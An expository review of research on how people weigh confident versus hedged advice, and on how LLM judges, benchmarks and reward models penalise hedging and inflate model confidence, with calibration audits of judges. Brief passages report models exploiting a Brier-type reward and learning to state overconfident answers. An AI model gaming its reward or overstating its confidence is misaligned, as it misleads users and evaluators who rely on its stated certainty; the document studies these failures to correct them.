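Research with children suggests that confidence and accuracy are each easy enough to use alone as cues but harder to combine. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested 96 four- and five-year-olds. With no other information, the children sided with a confident speaker over a hesitant one in 59% of trials. When the confident speaker had earlier made absurd mistakes, such as placing whales in the ground, and the hesitant one had been right, they sided with the confident speaker in only 41% of trials,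 and the older half did so in 32%. These children could weigh past mistakes against a confident manner, but the task did not require them to judge whether the speaker had been confident at the right times. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, found that adults consider whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy, while four-year-olds track only past accuracy. Birch and colleagues found some sensitivity to this match at around four, in a task where children could see whether a confident speaker had looked inside a box. However, even seven- and eight-year-olds did not distinguish justified from unjustified hesitancy.

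Adults who work together can also learn how far to trust a partner's confidence. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) analysed 29 pairs of men who had to say which of two brief displays contained a slightly stronger pattern. Each man privately marked an answer and his confidence in it, and when the answers differed, one of them decided for both. The paper compared these joint decisions with a formula that always adopted the more confident partner's answer. The formula did better than the stronger partner alone if the weaker one had at least about 60% of his skill. If the gap was wider, it did worse, because the weaker partner was sometimes the more confident one when he was wrong.

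Real pairs did as well as the formula when the partners were similar and better when they were not. They tended to side with the man whose confidence better distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones, although this explained only about 30% of the variation between pairs. They also received feedback during the task, though feedback isn't always essential. Pulford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs made better decisions by communicating even without it. Those partners had a common goal and no reason to exaggerate.

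### When checking is free, impossible or costly

In the witness studies, people learned the truth without having to look for it, which is unusual outside a laboratory. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied an adviser's confidence and accuracy independently, and then changed how hard it was to check the adviser's accuracy. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs by dividing 100% probability among 14 ten-pound intervals. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named one interval and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the true weight each time.

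To measure influence, Sah and colleagues calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}.$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 165 has an influence score of 0.75, because they moved three quarters of the way to the advice. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), and confidence had no significant effect on influence. But confidence raised the average credibility rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23.

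In the second experiment, 377 people did the same task with five photographs. Some received free feedback on whether the adviser was right, some could buy that feedback, and some received none. The table gives the average influence score.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference was statistically significant only in the bottom two rows. With free feedback, confidence may still have had some influence, but accuracy mattered much more. Without feedback, people followed confident advisers almost completely, whether the advisers were right or wrong. This was sensible if they assumed that advisers were honest, because 95% from a calibrated adviser deserves far more weight than 30%. The participants could not find out that this assumption was false.

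The more worrying case is when feedback was for sale, because people could have checked their adviser's accuracy and often chose not to. Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, when a perfect estimate earned two. Only 44% of participants ever bought any, including 53% of those with an unconfident adviser and 35% of those with a confident one, so confidence discouraged people from checking whether it was justified. Buyers gave confident and unconfident advisers almost the same influence (0.67 and 0.68), while those who never bought feedback gave them 0.83 and 0.42. However, people who chose to buy feedback may have been more careful to begin with.

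Sah and colleagues paid people using a variant of the Brier score that, as described in their footnote, isn't proper. Someone who thinks one of two intervals is 70% likely can expect 0.95 tickets for reporting 70% and 1.10 for reporting 100%. The rule was the same for every group, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but it may have encouraged people to move further towards a single interval than they otherwise would have.

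Effort may also explain why the stock-market students and the mock jurors behaved differently, since information about accuracy helps only if people can connect it to what the speaker was sure of. Sah and colleagues suspect that Price and Stone's students found it harder to compare confidence with accuracy. To do it properly, the students would have had to track many probabilities and outcomes for two advisers, while the mock jurors only had to notice one conspicuous mistake.

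### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argue that an honest adviser does not have to feign certainty, even before building up a record. They distinguish between sounding doubtful about one's own knowledge ("I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win") and stating an uncertain forecast with assurance ("There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win"). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, they varied the adviser's confidence and the forecast's uncertainty separately, mostly with advice about basketball and baseball games to be played that day.

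People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to advisers who gave a probability, a range of scores or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes passages from the paper showing that people even rated "a 57% chance" above a flat prediction. When one adviser made flat predictions and the other gave approximate chances, more than 80% chose the adviser who gave chances. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the word "probably" was an exception, as people rated "The Cubs will probably win" below the flat prediction.

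Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice, but this is weak evidence of how they used the probability. When there are only two teams, a 57% chance and a flat prediction lead to the same pick. Numerical forecasts are a better test because people can move towards them to varying degrees or reject them. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later let people choose between their own numerical forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always significant.

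People may be more receptive to uncertain advice about sport because everybody knows that the better team can lose. They can tell that an adviser who predicts a winner outright is overconfident, even without knowing the adviser's record. A factual question, by contrast, already has a settled answer, so "there is a 57% chance that Weghorst scored" can only describe the speaker's own ignorance, and people may hear it as "I'm not sure". *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* also finds that the listener matters, as people inclined to reflect rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. Forecasters could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, provided that it varied more from one prediction to the next. Listeners have reason to look for such variation, because a speaker who is equally sure of everything gives no sign of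 which claims are more likely to be right.

The rewording experiments with LLM judges used hedges such as "I'm not sure" and "probably", which also make a human adviser less credible. A judge that gave hedged answers lower scores would be treating them roughly as people treat advice they can't check. EMBER's annotators were in a different position because they had reference answers.

### Accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity together

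An ideal listener would use an adviser's accuracy to decide how far to trust them overall. The listener would use the adviser's average confidence to decide whether to adjust their numbers up or down, so that 90% from someone who habitually overstates by 20 points counts as 70%. The listener would use the adviser's sensitivity, also called discrimination, to decide how much more weight to give their confident advice than their hesitant advice. If sensitivity is zero, the listener should ignore changes in the adviser's confidence.

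Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested how close people come to this ideal. In two experiments, 89 people watched moving dots for half a second, estimated their direction and rated how likely their estimate was to be within ten degrees of the correct answer. They then saw a computer-generated adviser's estimate and confidence, and could revise their own answer. Each person worked with seven advisers in turn, for 54 rounds each, and saw the correct direction in every round.

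The advisers were modelled on the participant's own results. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other 20 points less. Two others differed in sensitivity, with confidence and accuracy correlating at about 0.7 for one and zero for the other. The last adviser matched the participant in every respect. For each round, a statistical model calculated the best possible final answer from the available information.

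People adjusted to the different advisers, and the advice generally made them more accurate, but they fell well short of the model. They gave too much weight to their own estimates and their own confidence, and they did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each piece of advice. Zonca and colleagues also examined an overreaction to advisers' average confidence, which did not predict accuracy in this design. Losses were particularly large with the best advisers.

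In the second experiment, participants received a description of each adviser's characteristics and of their own, but they still made the same errors. This limits what feedback can achieve, since participants had more information about their advisers than almost anyone has in practice and did not use it fully. The advisers were simple programs that showed a line and a number, so the results do not depend on charm or tone of voice. The results also do not show how people would have reacted to the same confidence expressed in words.

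### People reading AI output

People also judge a language model's answers partly by their wording and length. *What large language models know and what people think they know*, published by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in 2025, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. Readers overestimated how often the answers were right when the models wrote their usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates moved closer to the model's, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

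Wording can convey useful information if it is tied to the model's probabilities. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 participants answered medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it, and made their own answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons found that first-person doubt lowers an adviser's standing, and in this experiment the lower standing helped participants.

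None of these experiments showed people confident and hesitant versions of an LLM judge's verdict, so the effect on people who read verdicts is an inference. The inference is fairly strong for readers who see only the verdict and its justification, because they are in the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback, who followed a confident adviser almost completely. Readers who also have the two answers can check the verdict, but checking takes time, and a confident verdict may discourage it, as a confident adviser discouraged people from buying feedback. Raters who supply training data and have only a few minutes for each answer face the same temptation to skip the check.

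The wording of a verdict can also hide how close the decision was, since the explanation may be worded just as confidently at 55% as at 99%. Printing the probability would help, and the advice experiments suggest that giving a number reduces credibility less than saying "I'm not sure". But readers would still need to know how reliable that number is. People came to discount unjustified confidence when they could see a speaker's mistakes and match them to the claims the speaker had been sure of. The equivalent for a judge is its accuracy on checked verdicts at each level of confidence, for instance that it was right on 150 of the last 200 checked verdicts to which it gave about 90%.

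Participants in Zonca and colleagues' second experiment had that sort of information but applied it poorly. It is probably safer to correct the judge's stated confidence before the reader sees the verdict, and print 75% where the judge reported 90%.

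## What graders that penalise hedging teach the models they grade

In practice, the grades that raters and judges give also shape later models. Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks and keep the one with the best score. They also train models directly on rewards from raters, reward models or LLM judges. If graders mark down expressions of doubt, both practices favour a model that sounds sure even where it knows little. A developer who saw hedging reverse a ranking, as it did in EMBER, would have an obvious reason to train the model to hedge less.

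### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks reward guessing when they mark each answer only right or wrong. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and its expected score is higher if it has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because searches sometimes fail and guessing then still has the higher expected score.

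Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. Language models also do some of the grading in three of the other nine, where they may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI's New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* reproduces OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its models, which show how penalising hedging affects a ranking.

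| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it explains little about the model's tone. Under the SimpleQA rules, "I'm not sure, but I think it was Wout Weghorst" earns the same point as the bare name. A training reward that depends only on the final answer is also the same whether the model adds "60% confident" or "100% confident", so any pressure on wording has to come from graders that react to it.

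### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6. The rule is the same as the one Wang and colleagues tested, with $\lambda=t/(1-t)$.

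Like accuracy, this scheme is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. A model gets the best expected score by acting on its true belief, but the scheme records only which side of the threshold that belief is on. At $t=0.75$, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, and neither can gain by reporting how sure it is.

Asking each question at many thresholds fills this gap. A later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $x$ exceeds $t$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

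$$\int_0^x y\,dt+\int_x^1 t\,dt=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+y-(x-y)^2\bigr).$$

The squared term is the Brier penalty, so the full range of thresholds does reward exact confidence.

The 2026 paper also tests how the marking affects a developer's choices. Four leading models of 2025 answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

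| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but would adopt it for all of them after applying the stated penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three quarters of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though its instructions described the threshold.

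The experiment trained no model under either marking scheme, so it shows what the marking would lead a developer to select, not what a model would learn. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the original work as "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that none of the three possible marks fits an answer such as "I would guess".

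### Raters and reward models that mark down doubt

Graders' reactions to wording matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to maximise the reward model's scores. A bias against hedging can come from the raters or the reward model.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, had crowdworkers rate 1,500 outputs, and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which caused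 the other, since a good answer may also seem more assertive.

One study of preference data suggests that raters dislike hedging more than they like assertive wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Assertive phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). These differences are small, and one of the four datasets was synthetic.

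The reward model's own scores differed far more, averaging 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for assertive ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The test used only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. Still, a penalty for hedges is enough to make a model sound sure, since people in the same study relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on assertive ones.

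Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested that older reward model and four recent ones from near the top of a public ranking. They argue that a reward model capable of answering the question should prefer a direct right answer to a hedged right one, but a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one. All five preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged one. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

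Fein and colleagues also found a fix that takes little compute. They subtracted a reward model's average internal activity on direct answers from its average activity on hedged answers, which gives a direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of the activity that lies along that direction before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues did not train any language models on the adjusted scores, so the effect on the models being graded is unknown.

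### What happens after training on the scores

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a model picks up its grader's preferences. Leng and colleagues added a high confidence rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, whether raters had originally preferred or rejected the answer. Leng and colleagues then trained small models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

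The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
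| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Same, with corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Confidence requests, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The paper describes ordinary PPO as worsening calibration, but its figures are mixed. When Llama answered directly, ECE fell on four of the six tests, and accuracy rose on those four and one other. The evidence is clearer from the version in which some training prompts asked for a confidence rating, so that the reward model scored responses containing one. ECE then rose on five of the six tests. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 10.5% and ECE was 0.895. These sum to 1 and the AUC was 0.5, so the model must have stated full confidence in practically every answer. Results for a second model, Mistral-7B, were less uniform.

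Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that raters had liked and low stated confidence on answers they had rejected. They kept the language model's starting point and training prompts the same, which made this close to a controlled experiment. ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.121, so how the grader scored confidence did change the confidence that the graded model stated.

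Their other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The reward is then

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% adds 0.8 to its reward, and if it scores one point below, stating 90% subtracts 0.8. No answer key is needed, but if the reward model likes a false answer, the model learns to state high confidence in it.

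### Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

When the right answer is known, developers can put a proper scoring rule into the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state a probability $q$ with its answer and set the reward to $y-(q-y)^2$, one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. Apart from scale, this is the average over thresholds derived above. A model that reports its true probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$, which is still highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

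The log score would fail here, although it is also proper. Suppose the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right. With a log penalty, giving it with an honest 50% confidence has an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. The deliberate error scores better whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under the Brier version, the honest answer in this example has an expected reward of 0.25, and the deliberate error still earns zero.

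*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses penalty marking as the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewards abstention, and finds that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

These rewards can have unintended effects in training. Many methods score each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. If nearly all of them are wrong, a wrong answer with low confidence scores above average, and training reinforces it. *ConfClip* (2025) describes models drifting towards unconfident wrong answers in this way and limits the size of the reward to prevent it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) documents that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to exploit a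 Brier-type reward.

Reinforcement learning also has few chances to reward lower confidence if the model almost always states high confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to state a wider range of confidence levels, which improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

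### Is this why deployed models are overconfident?

Several studies show that graders penalise doubt, and Leng and colleagues show that training on such scores can raise stated confidence in small models. The claim that this explains the overconfidence of the large models people use is an inference, as is the claim that LLM judges' penalties for hedging have the same effect as a reward model's. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore overstates the evidence when it presents as established that raters' preference for confident answers leads models to fabricate them, and adds that LLM judges make the problem worse.

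Comparisons between finished models support the inference only weakly. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same rated quality, but the two models differed in many other ways. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared three related GPT-3 models. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than assertive phrases, while the RLHF version used more assertive phrases than hedges. This suggests that RLHF caused the shift, though OpenAI may have changed other things between versions.

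Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues, who attribute it mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic training data, and mentions that models may also imitate how people express certainty. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues for nearly the opposite view, that supervised fine-tuning tends towards calibrated confidence and reinforcement learning causes the overconfidence. The experiment by Leng and colleagues partly supports both views. The reward model made a difference, but ECE was already 0.208 before reinforcement learning began, so most of the miscalibration had another source. Fine-tuning on text written by other models could pass on their confident style, in which case graders would still be an indirect cause.

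Pretraining also causes errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated pretrained model should get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* stresses that a model can abstain. Gaps in its knowledge therefore don't explain why it answers anyway.

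Penalties for length could be another cause, because hedges add words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that discouraging long answers removes hedges and shifts the pressure towards confident wording, but it does not test that link directly.

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the inflated confidence to a small set of internal model components that respond little to whether the answer is right. Changing only the ten most influential ones improved calibration considerably. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results don't show when these components formed. They suggest comparing versions of the same model saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to find the stage at which the overconfidence appears.

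## Audits of judges' confidence against known answers

Zhao and colleagues examined models that were answering questions. A judge evaluates answers it is given, so its confidence needs a separate check. In an audit, researchers compare a judge's verdicts and confidence with verdicts known to be correct.

Tian and colleagues audited 14 models released in 2024 and 2025 on the 350 pairs of *JudgeBench*. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built these pairs from hard questions with checkable answers: college examinations, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those it got right only some of the time, reasoning that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each pair joins a right answer and a wrong one from the same model, so differences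 in style reveal little about which is right.

### High confidence at every level of accuracy

Tian and colleagues had each judge write a confidence from 0 to 100 and, separately, measured the agreement among ten verdicts. They also read the logits for eight of the models. The table gives their results for nine judges, with ECE in percentage points. The accuracy figures were obtained with written confidence.

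| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, written | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE, ten verdicts | ECE, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 89 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 90 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 82 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 90 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 89 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 47.4 | 89 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4 | 30.5 | 70 | 14.4 | – |
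| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9 | 57.0 | 84 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 95 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

DeepSeek-R1's written ECE is far lower than GPT-4o's, mainly, it seems, because DeepSeek-R1 was right more often. When a judge is overconfident at every level, adding its accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence. If it is underconfident at some levels, the sum is an upper limit. The sum is 89% for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which suggests that they wrote similar confidence numbers on average. For 13 of the 14 judges, it lies between 82% and 95%. Across all 14, accuracy and ECE have a correlation of −0.94, so ranking these judges by ECE is close to ranking them by accuracy.

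The Brier scores are consistent with this. GPT-4o scored 0.40, the same as a judge that is right half the time and writes 89% for every verdict, so its written confidence was probably little help in finding its errors. Only DeepSeek-R1 (0.13) and Qwen3-235B (0.16) did better than they would have by writing their own overall accuracy every time (0.18 and 0.17).

Claude Sonnet 4 was about as accurate as GPT-4.1 and had a much lower ECE, but the gap in ECE disappears when confidence comes from ten verdicts instead.

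For nine of the 14 judges, agreement among ten verdicts gave a higher ECE than written confidence did. GPT-4.1's written confidence averaged about 90%, but its ten verdicts agreed about 98% of the time, so it mostly repeated its mistakes. Three of the five exceptions were DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output, which reason at length before they answer. Their reasoning can differ between runs, so disagreement among their verdicts is more informative. Taking the majority of ten verdicts also raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 85.4%.

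### Why a two-way choice can score below 50%

Six of the 14 judges scored below 50%, probably because of the standard JudgeBench procedure. Tan and colleagues show each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Tossing a coin each time would therefore score 25% on average instead of 50%, and always picking the first answer would score zero. A guesser that picks the first answer with probability $f$ scores $f(1-f)$ on average. Guessing the same position about 72% of the time would give 20%, which is Mistral-Nemo's score.

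Tian and colleagues do not say how they handled the order, but one of their accuracy figures for GPT-4o, 50.86%, is the same as Tan and colleagues got with a plain prompt. Results also fit from a later audit, in which Li and colleagues showed judges the same 350 pairs once each in random order. GPT-4.1 got 71.7% right, compared with 63.1% in the earlier audit, and GPT-4.1 mini got 64.0%, compared with 55.7%.

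Suppose a judge is right in both orders on a share $c$ of the pairs and picks the same position both times on a share $r$. It is right in exactly one order on each of the latter pairs, so its average accuracy in a single order is

$$s=c+\frac{r}{2}.$$

If GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each contradicted themselves on about one pair in six, that would explain both differences, although the prompts also differed.

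Counting a judge as wrong when its verdict changes with the order of the answers raises its expected calibration error (ECE). The judge states its confidence in a single verdict, but the audit counts it as right only if it picks the correct answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random each time and reports 50% confidence is right in both orders only 25% of the time, so it looks 25 points overconfident. GPT-4.1's average written confidence of about 90% exceeds its two-order accuracy by 26 points but its one-order accuracy by only 18. The 8-point difference, nearly a third of its apparent overconfidence, may therefore come from the scoring.

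GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it was judging pairs of its own answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not improve on the second set (it went from 56.6% to 53.9%), probably because that set was harder for all the judges. Even so, GPT-4o's JudgeBench score isn't a reliable measure of its general accuracy as a judge.

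### A score for extreme confidence and a judge that reads other judges

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE pays too little attention to the verdicts people act on, such as those a data filter would accept without review. Their alternative, the TH-Score, looks only at verdicts with confidence within ten points of either end of the scale. If $A$ is the accuracy of those verdicts and $S$ is their share of all verdicts in percent, then

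$$\text{TH-Score}=\left(e^{A-0.5}-1\right)S.$$

The published scores are half of what this formula gives, but that does not change the ranking.

The score rises when a judge is right at very high confidence, but also when it reports very high confidence more often, so it can rank an overconfident judge above a better-calibrated one. The three judges from the earlier example are all right 80% of the time. The judge that always reports 99% is the worst calibrated but scores highest, at 35.0. The two-level judge, which reports 95% on the 60 verdicts it has most reason to trust, scores 34.1. The judge that always reports a perfectly calibrated 80% scores zero, because none of its verdicts fall in the range. A developer who selected judges by TH-Score would therefore favour exaggeration as long as the exaggerated verdicts were right more than half the time. Reporting how many verdicts a judge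 gives at 90% or more, and how many of them are right, would serve the same purpose without combining the two numbers.

Tian and colleagues also tried to improve the verdicts with a "fuser", a language model that reads several judges' verdicts, confidence and explanations before giving its own verdict. The best fuser, Qwen3-235B, was right on 86.3% of the pairs, with an ECE of 6.4. Judging alone, it had scored 77.4% with an ECE of 11.8, and a simple majority vote scored 80.0% with an ECE of 10.8. Here too, ECE fell because accuracy rose. Accuracy plus ECE rose from 89% to 93%, so Qwen3-235B was probably at least as confident as a fuser as it was alone.

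Of the 12 models Tian and colleagues tried as fusers, four beat the majority vote, one tied and seven did worse. GPT-4o overruled the majority wrongly on 112 pairs and rightly on only six, which brought its accuracy back to 49.7%. The best fuser's 86.3% is probably somewhat too high, because they picked it on the same 350 pairs they used to measure its accuracy.

### Why the numbers are inflated, and whether models act on them

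Models may write high confidence scores such as "90" out of habit, because people seldom write scores such as "55". Tian and colleagues' prompt may encourage this, as it asks for the verdict first, then the confidence score, then the explanation. A model that does no reasoning beforehand therefore has to give its score before it has written any justification.

Habit can't be the whole explanation, because the logits of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were even more extreme than the confidence numbers they wrote. These judges strongly favoured one letter before they stated any confidence. Zhao and colleagues identified internal components that raise confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is right, which would fit this pattern. But their experiments don't show whether these components also affect a model's confidence when it judges.

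Part of the inflation comes from the test items. Tan and colleagues selected pairs for their difficulty, and a judge whose confidence suits ordinary questions will look overconfident on a set like that. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) found that whether its eight typed decision models were overconfident depended on the items. All eight were more confident than accurate on 439 pairs with debatable differences in quality, but less confident than accurate on 533 pairs with obvious differences. The model Kev, for example, averaged 71% confidence with 65% accuracy on the first set and 79% confidence with 99% accuracy on the second.

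Models also make poor use of the confidence they state. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed rule with the models' own choices about abstaining, and the results suggest that even badly inflated confidence scores contain information the models don't act on. If the same is true of judging, a judge that states 55% confidence will not abstain on its own, so its users have to set a threshold outside the model.

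### Newer models

Most of the models Tian and colleagues audited are now much weaker than the best models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer ones, but on answering questions, not on judging. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. The questions covered physical scenarios, multi-step arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The questions are private, so no model could have learned the answers from a published copy of the test.

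Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and reported either about 25% or at least 80% confidence on almost all its answers. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did slightly worse at high effort, with 0.121.

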